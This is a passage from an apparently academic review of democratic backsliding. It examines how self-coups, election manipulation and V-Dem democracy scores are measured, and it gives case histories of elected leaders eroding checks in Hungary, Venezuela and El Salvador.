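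The aid sanctions that Bermeo credits with reducing coups may do little to deter self-coups, which oust no government. In an illustrative test, Goldsmith found that countries receiving more economic aid after a self-coup were less likely to hold competitive elections, a different pattern from that after ordinary coups. Perhaps donors keep funding a president they already deal with, and the money helps that president stay in power. The test cannot establish this, because donors may give more to countries where elections were unlikely anyway. Chin and Wright suggest two other causes, a weakening of the norm that democracies punish coups and the spread of politics built around a single leader, but say the question needs more research.

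### The Capitol attack under different rules

On 6 January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol while Congress was meeting to confirm Donald Trump's defeat in the 2020 election. Researchers at the Cline Center first coded the attack as an attempted "dissident coup", their category for attempts by discontented groups. According to PolitiFact, they said at the time that clear evidence of executive branch involvement would also make it an attempted auto-coup. They define an auto-coup as one in which an incumbent uses illegal or extra-legal means to assume extraordinary powers, seize the powers of another branch, or render the legislature or judiciary powerless.

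In December 2022 the Cline Center added the second label. In an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, the center pointed to evidence gathered over nearly two years, including by the House of Representatives, that Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace the authority of the legislative branch. Its coders changed the classification because they had learned more about what the president did, and they applied the same definitions the center had used since 2013.

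Chin and Wright also include the episode, but they define it by Trump's pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the result, so they would count a self-coup attempt even if no crowd had reached the Capitol. Marshall and Marshall's rule excludes it because no autocratic regime followed, and Bermeo's excludes it because nobody suspended the constitution. Powell and Thyne would not count Trump's part in it either, because he was the sitting president. The event seems to fit the thesis's rule as a failed attempt to extend a term. Under Goldsmith's tests, the hardest question is how directly the president was involved, which the Cline Center took two years to answer.

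Requiring a self-coup to be illegal also affects which cases are counted. Chin and Wright exclude Bolivia in 2017, where the courts allowed President Evo Morales to escape his term limit, because the procedure was constitutional. That is consistent with their definition, but it means that a leader who already controls the courts can do lawfully what another leader could do only by breaking the law. If two presidents stayed on for a forbidden third term, one with the approval of a constitutional court packed beforehand and the other in defiance of a court ruling, only the second would appear on a list of self-coups.

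Aggrandizement can therefore lower the number of self-coups without making leaders any less willing to seize power. This effect alone could explain some of the trade-off Bermeo observed, in which self-coups fell as aggrandizement rose. The rise in self-coups since about 2014 is also more striking because a growing number of leaders chose an illegal route even though more legal ones were available.

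Researchers can avoid the problem by counting incumbent takeovers, a category that does not depend on legality. This changes the unit of measurement. A takeover may last for years, so compilers record its start date and duration. A count of takeovers can show how often leaders expand their power but not, by itself, whether a slow takeover included a sudden act. Goldsmith's flashpoint dates are more useful for that, and he notes that the two categories overlap.

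A longer series gives some reason to doubt that any of these trends is permanent. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, recorded how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. Coups and incumbent-guided transformations were the two most common ways overall, and the frequency of particular kinds of breakdown rose and fell in cycles. Their regimes include monarchies and dictatorships, so the pattern may not hold for modern democracies. Still, rulers have long remade regimes from within, and a decline over fifteen or twenty years could be the low part of a cycle.

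### What the election data record

For elections, Bermeo relies on NELDA (National Elections Across Democracy and Autocracy), a dataset associated with the political scientist Susan Hyde. Its coders answer a fixed set of mostly yes-or-no questions about each national election. The questions include whether Western monitors alleged vote fraud, whether the government harassed the opposition, and whether it prevented opposition leaders from running. Using the same questions makes thousands of elections comparable, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how extensive the abuse was, so a few stuffed ballot boxes and an invented national total can both be coded "yes".

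Bermeo's figures cover countries that became democracies after 1975 and are percentages of the elections that Western monitors observed. Allegations of vote fraud declined between 1991 and 2012, while harassment of the opposition and disqualification of its leaders increased between 1991 and 2010. Fraud was alleged in at most 14 percent of monitored elections in any period, and harassment and disqualification each occurred in at most 10 percent. At such low levels, a handful of elections can account for a visible rise or fall. The last period in the fraud series also covers only two years, while the others cover five.

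The rate of alleged fraud also depends on which elections are observed. If monitors observed 50 elections in one period and 100 in the next, and alleged fraud in six each time, the rate would fall from 12 to 6 percent with no reduction in fraud. That could happen if observers began by visiting the most suspicious elections and later attended almost all of them. But Bermeo also cites experienced observers, who told researchers that cheating had become subtler, and a study of African elections that found ballot-stuffing and falsified counts relatively rare. The study rated the vote count more highly than any other part of the process.

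Bermeo agrees that electoral misconduct as a whole has not declined, and she counts cheating that has moved to an earlier stage as strategic manipulation. Her claim therefore already includes much of the objection that leaders have become better at hiding fraud and that monitors can report only what they detect.

The objection has more force if leaders still falsify votes on polling day but do it without being detected. The best reply is based on parallel vote tabulation, in which independent groups collect results from individual polling stations and compare their total with the official one. To pass that check, a government has to falsify the votes at the stations themselves, which takes many more accomplices than changing a number at headquarters. Monitoring also improved over the period, which should have increased allegations. But a parallel count cannot expose ballots that officials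 stuffed before the count began, or votes cast in the names of people who do not exist. Blatant fraud probably became rarer in monitored elections in newer democracies, but allegations cannot measure how far hidden fraud replaced it.

Better observation could distort the other series as well. Once monitors began arriving weeks before the vote, they could see harassment that earlier missions had missed, which would make harassment appear to increase.

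### Elections since 2012

More recent research examines how well manipulation works rather than how common it is. Descamps and Marx (2026) find that winners of national elections have a short-lived advantage in the next one, and that this advantage is largest in the most and least democratic countries. In established democracies, it comes from gains in the winners' later electoral performance. In less democratic regimes, it comes from manipulating the timing of elections and the conditions under which parties compete. This supports Bermeo's view that leaders can gain a lot before polling day.

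Incumbents who manipulate elections still have a real chance of losing, and those who lose must decide whether to accept the result. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* examines 105 elections from 1995 to 2024 in which an incumbent or the incumbent's party sought re-election while democracy was eroding. The incumbents lost 30 of them. They lost 22 of 54 (41 percent) in countries that were still democracies and 8 of 51 (16 percent) in autocracies. The gap does not measure the effect of autocracy alone, since a country may count as an autocracy because its government makes elections hard to lose. The figures also leave out leaders who cancelled the vote.

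In Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election, the authorities barred María Corina Machado, the winner of the opposition's primary, from running against Nicolás Maduro, so the opposition ran a retired diplomat, Edmundo González, in her place. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with just over 51 percent of the vote and never published the results by polling station. Opposition volunteers collected the printed tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines and posted them online. The sheets showed González with about two-thirds of the vote. The Carter Center, which had sent observers, said it could not verify the official result and that the election had not met international standards.

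Maduro's government first used strategic manipulation, excluding the strongest candidate. When that failed to produce a majority, it appears to have announced a false total. It did little to hide this, since withholding the polling-station results drew attention to them. The tally sheets provided much the kind of evidence that advocates of parallel counts hope for, but Maduro still took office for another term. Exposing fraud deters a leader only if soldiers, judges or foreign governments will act on the evidence.

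Venezuela's 2024 election is evidence against the broad claim that modern strongmen no longer need to steal votes. Some manage without fraud while they are popular and return to it when they lose support. The election does not directly contradict Bermeo's figures, which cover democracies, because Venezuela had by then been an autocracy for years on most measures.

Guinea-Bissau's election of November 2025, in which a challenger was barred from running, fits the manipulation trend more simply. It can't be used in a data series on fraud, because the coup left no declared vote total to check.

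## What democracy indices show about speed and breakdown

Lists of coups and self-coups miss a president who spends eight years weakening the courts and the press without doing anything that counts as a coup. Democracy indices can detect this decline because they score every country every year. Much of the research on how fast democracies decline and how often they collapse uses V-Dem's indices.

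### How V-Dem turns ratings into scores

V-Dem asks country experts a fixed set of questions about each year. For example, experts rate whether a national election was free and fair on a scale from 0, meaning the official result had little to do with the will of the people, to 4, meaning any flaws were minor and largely unintentional. Five to ten experts usually answer each question for a country, and they often disagree. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng put the typical spread (standard deviation) of experts' answers at 20 to 25 percent of the scale, or almost a full point on a 0-to-4 scale.

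V-Dem's researchers use a statistical model to combine the experts' answers and estimate how strict each expert is. If one expert gives a 2 wherever another gives a 3, the model treats the gap as a difference in strictness and adjusts for it. The resulting score has a margin of error. The model assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time, so if all the experts lower their ratings in the same year, the country's score falls.

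*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) tracks changes around the world using several indices built from the estimates. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials actually govern, free expression and freedom of association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds legislative and judicial limits on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law. Both run from 0 to 1.

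### How V-Dem dates a decline

V-Dem researchers identify periods of decline with a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation. They look for years in which a country's Electoral Democracy Index falls by more than 0.01, and they record an episode of autocratization if the losses add up to more than 0.1 within several years. The episode is dated from the first loss. They treat smaller movements as noise. An episode ends when the score levels off for several years or starts to rise, so a country can leave the list of declining countries without becoming more democratic, as Russia and Türkiye did after settling into stable autocracy.

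Researchers backdate episodes to the start of the decline, so counts for the most recent years are always incomplete. Cambodia and Croatia joined the list only with the 2025 data, though Cambodia's decline is dated from 2015 and Croatia's from 2012. A country that has lost 0.08 since 2022 is not on the list yet and may never be.

The choice of index also affects how early the method detects executive aggrandizement. The method uses the electoral index, which leaves out legislative and judicial limits on the executive. A president who weakened only the courts and parliament would therefore not trigger an episode until free expression, association or elections suffered too. When a leader starts with the courts, the recorded start may come some time after the first serious step.

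### Coups, invasions and gradual erosion

*A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg 2019) sorts the declines of democracies since 1900 by method and groups them into three waves, the last of which began in the 1990s. In the first two waves, military coups accounted for 39 percent of cases and foreign invasions for 29 percent, leaving at most 32 percent for self-coups and everything else. In the third wave, 70 percent of cases were democratic erosion, in which leaders gain power legally and then gradually undermine democratic norms without abolishing institutions such as parliament.

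Fewer invasions would raise erosion's share of cases even if elected leaders behaved as before, but that can't explain the whole change. Excluding invasions, coups made up about 55 percent of the earlier cases, whereas coups, self-coups and invasions together made up no more than 30 percent of the later ones. This supports Bermeo's account of the changing mix, but because each episode has a single label, the data can't show whether years of erosion ended in one sudden act.

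Lührmann and Lindberg also found that scores fell much more slowly in the third wave than in the earlier ones. An earlier version of their research, *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (2018), described the declines as relatively mild and said panic was not warranted, since the share of countries that were democracies was still close to its all-time high. Lindberg has since become more pessimistic. In an article that Nord and colleagues summarize, he counts 105 episodes in 75 countries over the past 25 years and calls the current wave worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude.

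Tomini (2021) argues that researchers should stop thinking in waves because the concept has little explanatory power. Countries in the same wave may be declining for unrelated reasons. The shift from coups to executive aggrandizement could still be real, but the label "third wave" does not explain it.

### How many declines end in breakdown

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025. Twenty-eight of them were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those 28 had become autocracies by the end of the year. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive.

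The figure of 15 out of 28, or 54 percent, does not establish this, because it describes the countries on the list at one moment and the outcome in 13 of them is still undecided. Eight of those 13 had joined the list only in the latest two reports. Further breakdowns among the 13 would raise the figure.

The list also leaves out countries that recovered. Poland and Brazil are no longer on it because their scores are rising. Hungary, which V-Dem has classified as an autocracy since 2018, was still on it in 2025 because its decline was continuing. A snapshot is more likely to include countries with long declines, which can make breakdown look more common than it is.

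An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose five democracies start to decline every year. Three recover after two years, while the other two break down after three years and keep declining for another seven. After ten years, the list contains 6 countries that will recover, 6 that will break down and 14 that already have. A snapshot would show that 14 of the 26, or 54 percent, had broken down, although only 40 percent of democracies that start to decline do so.

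The 54 percent average also combines two groups of democracies with different breakdown rates, so it is a poor guide to the prospects of either. Nord and colleagues separate declines that follow a recent period of democratization, which they call "Bell-turns", from those that follow relative stability. Of the 14 Bell-turn countries that had been democracies, 10 have broken down, or 71 percent. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 5 breakdowns among 14 more stable democracies, or 36 percent. These percentages have the same snapshot problem as the average, and the stable group includes several new cases, such as the United Kingdom and Italy.

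It also does not measure the risk from executive aggrandizement alone, because the 15 breakdowns include Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers took power, and Libya, which had a civil war. Some classifications are uncertain too. Mexico and Indonesia count as autocracies, but both are close enough to the dividing line that they could still be democracies within the margin of error.

Completed declines give a better estimate of how often democracies survive. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) separates a democracy's ability to avoid a decline from its ability to survive one, and finds that only about one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. That rate is worse than the snapshot suggests, but the study includes coups, in which the decline and the breakdown are often the same event, and excludes small losses that countries quickly repaired. Breakdown was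 much less common among Laebens's cases, which include failed attempts at incumbent takeover. The estimated survival rate depends heavily on how much damage a country must suffer before researchers include it.

### Are today's declines easier to reverse?

Bermeo suggested that the newer forms of backsliding would be easier to reverse than the older ones, and the overall recovery rates support this. Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70 percent of declines in the current wave have turned into recoveries, compared with 52 percent for the whole period since 1900, a figure they cite from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025). These researchers count a recovery, or "U-turn", if democratization begins within five years of the end of a decline.

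A 70 percent recovery rate is compatible with the finding that four in five declining democracies break down, because a country can break down and then recover, and because the 70 percent also includes autocracies that became harsher and then milder. Nine of the ten countries now in a U-turn began as democracies. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed their decline without breaking down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia became autocracies and then restored democracy, although Zambia has since become an autocracy again. Benin is still an autocracy.

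Some recoveries are modest. Tunisia's score rose when elections resumed after President Kais Saied's self-coup, but most parties boycotted them, and Nord and colleagues call the result a merely "technical" U-turn. Elections held by a junta can raise a score in the same way. The higher recovery rate may therefore partly reflect pressure on coup leaders to hold elections, which is not evidence of how easily aggrandizement can be undone.

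Testing Bermeo's claim properly would require comparing recovery rates after coups, self-coups and gradual erosion in countries that started at similar levels of democracy. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that self-coups did longer-lasting damage than ordinary coups, which is evidence against the claim, but its comparison includes many coups in autocracies.

Nord and colleagues report that most U-turns begin around the end of the first electoral cycle. This fits Hern and Jacob's finding that autocratizing incumbents lose elections far more often while their countries are still democracies. A gradual decline may be fairly easy to reverse at first but much harder once the leader has won another term.

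### Coup-sized falls without a coup

The table shows the total change in the Liberal Democracy Index for seven ongoing declines that began in democracies. The last column shows the average change per year.

| Country | Measured from | Change by 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2009 | −0.451 | −0.028 |
| Serbia | 2009 | −0.313 | −0.020 |
| India | 2008 | −0.309 | −0.018 |
| Mexico | 2019 | −0.207 | −0.035 |
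| Slovakia | 2022 | −0.187 | −0.062 |
| Argentina | 2023 | −0.171 | −0.086 |
| United States | 2023 | −0.218 | −0.109 |

The newest declines look the fastest partly because of how the list is compiled. A decline that began after 2023 can appear on the list by 2025 only if the country lost more than 0.1 on the electoral index in two years. A country that started to decline in 2023 at Hungary's average pace would not be on the list yet. The table is therefore not evidence that elected leaders in general now dismantle democracy faster than they used to.

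The V-Dem Institute reports that the United States' score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, moving the country from 20th to 51st place among 179 nations. A decline of similar size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight years in Serbia and about a decade in India and Türkiye.

Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year drops. Five followed military coups: Fiji in 2000, Thailand in 2006 and 2014, Myanmar in 2021 and Burkina Faso in 2022. The sixth followed Saied's self-coup in Tunisia. Nord and colleagues add that El Salvador's fall under President Nayib Bukele between 2019 and 2021 was almost as rapid as those after military coups.

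V-Dem's experts attributed much of the American decline to Congress. The index of legislative limits on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, its lowest level in over a century. The rating for congressional oversight, on a scale from 0 to 4, dropped from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. Nord and colleagues point out that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, many on major issues, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all minor. The score for limits imposed by the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025.

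Election quality did not contribute to the fall, because experts rate it only in national election years. The 2025 scores carry over the ratings for the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. The electoral index still fell from 0.84 to 0.74, mostly because it also measures free expression, which declined. The ratings for the November 2026 midterm elections could lower the score further, or show that elections have held up while other parts of democracy weakened.

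In a commentary included in Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticize the report's "inflated language" and some of its methods. They note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. They also object to weighting by population, which lets a few large countries drive the global trend. Yet they call the American decline "the big story" of the year and agree that it was the largest annual fall in the country's history.

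Nord and colleagues cite analyses from the Carnegie Endowment, the Financial Times and the Century Foundation that also see an unusually rapid decline in the United States. Observers agree less about how to classify the country now. The political scientist Steven Levitsky describes it as a form of authoritarianism, while V-Dem's researchers classify it as an electoral democracy that might, within the margin of error, still be a liberal one.

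The American and Salvadoran cases fit poorly with definitions that require aggrandizement to be slow. Nord and colleagues still apply Bermeo's term to the United States. The index suggests that an elected executive can weaken many checks at once, as fast as a coup would, while competitive elections continue.

### Have the experts become stricter?

All these findings depend on the experts' judgment. Little and Meng accept that countries such as Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, but they doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic. They looked for indicators that require little judgment, starting with whether incumbents lose elections. If leaders everywhere were tilting the rules in their own favor, incumbents should be winning more often. But the rate at which ruling parties lose has stayed fairly constant since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything,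 fallen.

Other indicators were mostly stable too. From 2000 to 2018, leaders reached the end of their final permitted term 234 times. They tried to stay on in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Every attempt took place in an authoritarian or hybrid regime. The number of journalists in jail rose, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng combined a dozen such measures into an index, which in 2020 was close to its highest level.

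They suggest that the experts may have changed. Their argument comes down to a simple equation:

*change in the average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias*

News coverage of backsliding has grown, so experts may hear about abuses that earlier experts would have missed, or judge the same abuse more harshly. V-Dem's model can correct for one unusually strict expert but not for a shift that affects all of them at once, because it treats each expert's strictness as constant over time.

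Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, argue that findings about backsliding depend on what researchers mean by democracy and how they measure it. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, makes a similar point about Freedom House, a US organization whose ratings of political rights and civil liberties cover much more than electoral competition. Freedom House had recorded 17 years of global decline, and she disputes the idea that an American media echo chamber explains the trend. V-Dem can partly answer the same charge, since 61 percent of its experts were born in or live in the main country they rate.

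In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to approximate experts' scores. This makes the scores less sensitive to changing moods, but it captures only erosion that leaves observable traces.

Executive aggrandizement often leaves few such traces because leaders choose methods that look legal and ordinary. Global averages can also hide serious damage in a minority of countries. Suppose incumbents in 90 democracies each have a 40 percent chance of losing, and 15 of them change the rules in their own favor enough to halve that chance. The average falls only to about 37 percent, a change that would be hard to see in a noisy series.

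The two sides are also closer on elections than the dispute suggests. The four V-Dem investigators report that, in countries that still hold regular elections, experts' ratings of electoral quality have stayed roughly flat on average over the past decade. The decline started with freedom of expression and association. If experts had become more pessimistic about everything, their ratings of elections should have fallen too. They could still have become stricter about the media in particular, so this evidence weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

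Little and Meng (2024) say in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to critics, that everyone in the debate agrees that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries. Their objection applies most strongly to small changes in the global average. It applies less to the 2025 drop in the US score, because a gradual change in standards would not lower one country's score by 0.18 in a year while leaving most others almost unchanged. A sudden bias specific to the United States is harder to exclude, because more than three-quarters of V-Dem's experts have doctorates, and American academics had watched the administration use federal funding to pressure universities.

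### Why a yearly score cannot identify a rupture

Even a perfectly accurate index would have trouble showing whether one act caused a decline. Experts rate a whole year, so a score can fall by 0.18 because soldiers seized power one morning or because an administration took hundreds of smaller steps. Myanmar in 2021 and the United States in 2025 both had large drops, but only Myanmar's can be traced to a single act.

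A researcher who had only the scores might also date a rupture to the wrong year, because the largest drop can come later. Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in July 2021, but the country's largest one-year fall came in 2022.

The schedule for rating elections can make a gradual decline look sudden. If a government spends four years packing the electoral commission and intimidating the opposition, some of the damage may enter the index only at the next national election. The score then drops in one year, although no single act that year was decisive. A sudden breakdown can also have little effect on the score if the country was already near the bottom of the scale.

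Researchers need records of individual events to find out what happened. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to measures, recommends expert ratings for comparing trends and event data for seeing how erosion and resistance unfold. It warns that events are hard to add up across countries. The Trump Action Tracker, for instance, lists 2,651 actions and statements that its compilers consider authoritarian. This total counts a threat the same as an order that officials carry out, although only the order tests whether anyone will refuse to obey.

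## Case histories of democracies eroded by their elected leaders

Elected leaders in Hungary, Venezuela, El Salvador and Bolivia weakened the checks on their own power, with very different outcomes. Each case history covers whether there was a legal break or a test of obedience, and whether a single act decided the outcome or confirmed the result of earlier steps.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 percent of the list vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Two-thirds of its members could amend the constitution in one vote, with no referendum, so Orbán could change almost any rule that constrained him and seldom needed to break the law.

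Since 1995, Hungary's constitution had required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new one, which should have slowed Viktor Orbán down. But the clause could itself be repealed by an ordinary two-thirds vote, and Fidesz repealed it that way. The repeal was probably the closest Hungary came to a legal break, because it defeated the clause's purpose while following the letter of the amendment rule.

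Fidesz took longer to subdue the Constitutional Court. In 2010 it changed the nomination rules so that the governing side could choose new judges alone. After the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay that autumn, parliament took away its power to review most budget and tax laws. In 2011 the majority enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without opposition votes. It also cut short the term of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticized its judicial reforms.

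The court still blocked the government as late as January 2013, when it annulled a voter registration scheme, which Fidesz then dropped. Two months later parliament passed the Fourth Amendment, which wrote several provisions the court had annulled into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the substance of future amendments. The amendment is the best candidate for a rupture in Hungary's checks, if there was one. But nobody had to decide whether to obey it, and it mostly hastened what Fidesz's appointments to the court would have achieved anyway, since the party's nominees were gaining a majority there at about the same time.

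A 2011 law made similar changes to elections. It cut parliament to 199 seats, abolished the second round of voting and gave the winner extra list seats as "compensation". Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with only 45 percent of the list vote. It held such a majority for 14 years in all, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). V-Dem has classified Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, although no single act ended competition.

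Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar. Tisza won 53.18 percent of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.61 percent, on a record turnout of almost 80 percent (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). The final count gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats, Fidesz and its ally 52, and the radical right Our Homeland six (bne IntelliNews, *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza*, 2026). Orbán conceded, and no soldier or election official had to choose between him and the winner. The new government took office thirty days after the vote, which Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026), a German association for the study of southeast Europe, calls the fastest government formation since 1990.

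Végh (2026) emphasizes in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that Fidesz lost under the system it had built to entrench itself. The seat bonus magnified the defeat. Sadurski (2026) notes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the result almost exactly mirrored that of 2022, when Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats.

Without the bonus, if the three parties had divided the seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, enough to govern but 24 short of two-thirds. Magyar would then have faced a president and Constitutional Court judges chosen under Orbán, and could not have amended the constitution without Fidesz votes.

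With 141 seats he could. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting terms since 1990, which bars Orbán from returning. Antena 3's *Ungaria limitează la opt ani mandatul de premier* reports that Fidesz called the change retroactive and tailor-made, while Tisza replied that it only governs future appointments and will bind Magyar too. On 13 July a further amendment passed by 139 votes to 6. Its provisions, as Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* lists them, included the following:

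- The term of the president, Tamás Sulyok, would end the day after the amendment took effect.
- Nobody who had sat in parliament for twelve years, or won a seat three times, could stand again.
- Constitutional judges would once more retire at 70.
- The court's jurisdiction would extend to budget and tax questions.
- Fewer laws would need a two-thirds majority.

The retirement rule would remove four of the fifteen judges, including the court's president, and the twelve-year limit would keep several prominent Fidesz politicians off the ballot, according to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*. Magyar had warned Sulyok that if he refused to sign, parliament would begin removing him and its speaker would sign instead. Sulyok denounced the procedure as a violation of the rule of law and left office on 20 July. In August parliament replaced him with Baka,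 the judge whom Fidesz had dismissed in 2011. Fidesz boycotted the vote because it did not recognize Sulyok's dismissal, according to Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026).

On paper, some of this meets Laebens's test for backsliding, since one majority acted against a president and several judges and also narrowed the field of candidates. Human Rights Watch said that the amendment recalled the Fidesz era. Before his nomination, Baka had defended it by arguing that a state under the rule of law could not use such measures, but that Orbán had turned Hungary into a captured state. The measures that restrict the new government, such as the court's wider powers, are a better defence. Tisza has also said that it wants to make constitutional majorities harder to win. If it does so before the next election, it will have given up the power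 that both governments used. Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of Hungarian constitutional law, argued in an interview with ECPS, a research centre on populism, that the next election is the real test.

Hungary shows that voters can remove a government after sixteen years of democratic erosion without a rupture. Undoing the erosion took a supermajority that a similar vote under fairer rules would not have produced.

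### Venezuela from 1999 to 2017

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999, when his supporters held only about a third of the seats in Congress. As Riedl, McCoy and colleagues recount in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, he called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution, and the Supreme Court allowed it even though the existing constitution did not provide for such a step. His supporters won a supermajority in the assembly, which took over lawmaking from the elected Congress. Rafael Correa later followed a similar route in Ecuador.

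Opponents of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, tried to remove him in a coup in April 2002, which collapsed within two days. They then tried an oil strike and, in 2004, a recall vote, which he won. That year his allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. In 2005 the opposition boycotted the legislative election, which left his supporters with every seat in the assembly. Voters narrowly rejected an end to presidential term limits in 2007 but approved it in 2009.

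Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, end their Venezuelan case in 2009 and classify it as a completed takeover. That date looks early given the legislative election of December 2015. The opposition won 112 of 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority, helped by rules that Chávez's side had designed to favour the largest party.

Venezuela's opposition won a two-thirds majority in the legislature, but because the country has a presidential system, Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, stayed in office, with the army and the courts still on his side. A similar victory in Hungary would have brought the opposition into government. In its last weeks, the outgoing assembly appointed 13 Supreme Court judges. The court then suspended three opposition deputies over alleged vote-buying, which left the opposition short of two-thirds. When the new assembly seated them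 anyway, the court declared it in contempt and its acts void.

Three later events could each be considered the point of rupture. The first and least dramatic was the suspension of the effort to recall Maduro. The constitution lets voters recall a president halfway through the term. If Maduro lost a recall vote before 10 January 2017, the country would hold a new presidential election, but if he lost later, his vice-president would serve out the term. The electoral council spent months checking the first batch of signatures and scheduled the main collection for late October 2016. Days before it was due to start, criminal courts in several states annulled the first batch, citing fraud, and the council suspended the whole process. The council had also just postponed the regional elections due in December.

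On 29 March 2017 the Supreme Court announced that it would exercise the assembly's powers for as long as the assembly remained in contempt. The attorney general, Luisa Ortega Díaz, who had been loyal to the government until then, called this a rupture of the constitutional order, and the court withdrew the key passages within days.

Maduro then decreed a constituent assembly on 1 May without first asking voters whether they wanted one, which Chávez had done in 1999. The electoral rules gave small municipalities disproportionate weight and reserved seats for groups such as workers and pensioners. The opposition boycotted the vote in July. Smartmatic, the company that had supplied the voting machines, said that the authorities had overstated turnout by at least a million votes. In August the new assembly dismissed Ortega and gave itself the power to legislate. More than a hundred people had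 died in four months of protest. Apart from scattered mutinies, the armed forces had stayed loyal to Maduro.

Of the three acts, the suspension of the recall in October 2016 is the strongest candidate for the one that ended effective competition for the presidency, although it looked more like a procedural dispute than a seizure of power. Without it, Maduro would have faced a vote that he looked very likely to lose, in time to force a new presidential election. The ruling of 29 March 2017 changed very little, because the elected assembly had already been unable to make effective laws for more than a year. Even without the constituent assembly, the court could probably have gone on blocking the legislature as before.

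In Venezuela, the events of 2017 were a clearer break with the law and a harder test of obedience than the blocking of the recall vote in 2016, but they protected a result that the electoral council and the courts had already secured. Blocking the recall had itself depended on years of appointments, so the idea of one decisive act fits Venezuela only loosely. In 2024, Maduro's side claimed victory without publishing the local counts, under the same system that had blocked the recall.

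### El Salvador since 2019

Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019 without a legislative majority. In February 2020 he entered the legislature with armed soldiers to press its members to approve a security loan, but he left without shutting the legislature down. During the pandemic, the Constitutional Chamber, the five Supreme Court judges who review laws, ruled against his detention of people who broke the lockdown, and he openly refused to comply.

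President Nayib Bukele's party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's legislature in February 2021, giving it a two-thirds majority on its own. When the new legislature first met on 1 May, 64 members voted to dismiss all five constitutional judges. The majority then dismissed the attorney general, whose office had been investigating members of the government, and named replacements for all six that night. The dismissed judges ruled within hours that their removal was unconstitutional, but the ruling had no effect, and police escorted the new judges into the court building.

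The legislature could formally remove judges by a two-thirds vote, but only for causes already set out in law. The majority gave the judges no hearing and offered little beyond disagreement with their pandemic rulings. The removal therefore probably broke the law, even though the legislature acted by roll-call vote. Supporters could reply that voters had just given New Ideas the necessary two-thirds and that the judges had ruled in their own case, but winning those seats did not give the party a legal cause for removal.

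It also briefly tested whether the police would obey. If they had kept the replacement judges out, the country would have had two rival courts.

In September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could seek a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long understood several articles of the constitution to forbid it. This allowed Bukele to run in February 2024, and he won with about 85 percent of the vote. Legislators had reduced the size of their chamber before the election, and his party won 54 of the 60 seats. The constitution had required one legislature to approve an amendment and the next one to ratify it, but in January 2025 the majority finished changing this rule so that a single legislature could do both. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six.

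The removal of the judges ended effective checks on Bukele's power on a known date, less than two years into his presidency, and most of the aggrandizement came afterwards. The effect on elections is harder to judge. Murders had fallen steeply, especially after the government declared a state of emergency in 2022 and jailed tens of thousands of people as suspected gang members. Bukele was popular enough that he would probably have won a fair contest, but he could not lawfully have run if the judges had been independent.

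His case also fits two of Bermeo's categories. The use of a legislative vote suggests aggrandizement, and the speed and lack of legal grounds suggest a self-coup.

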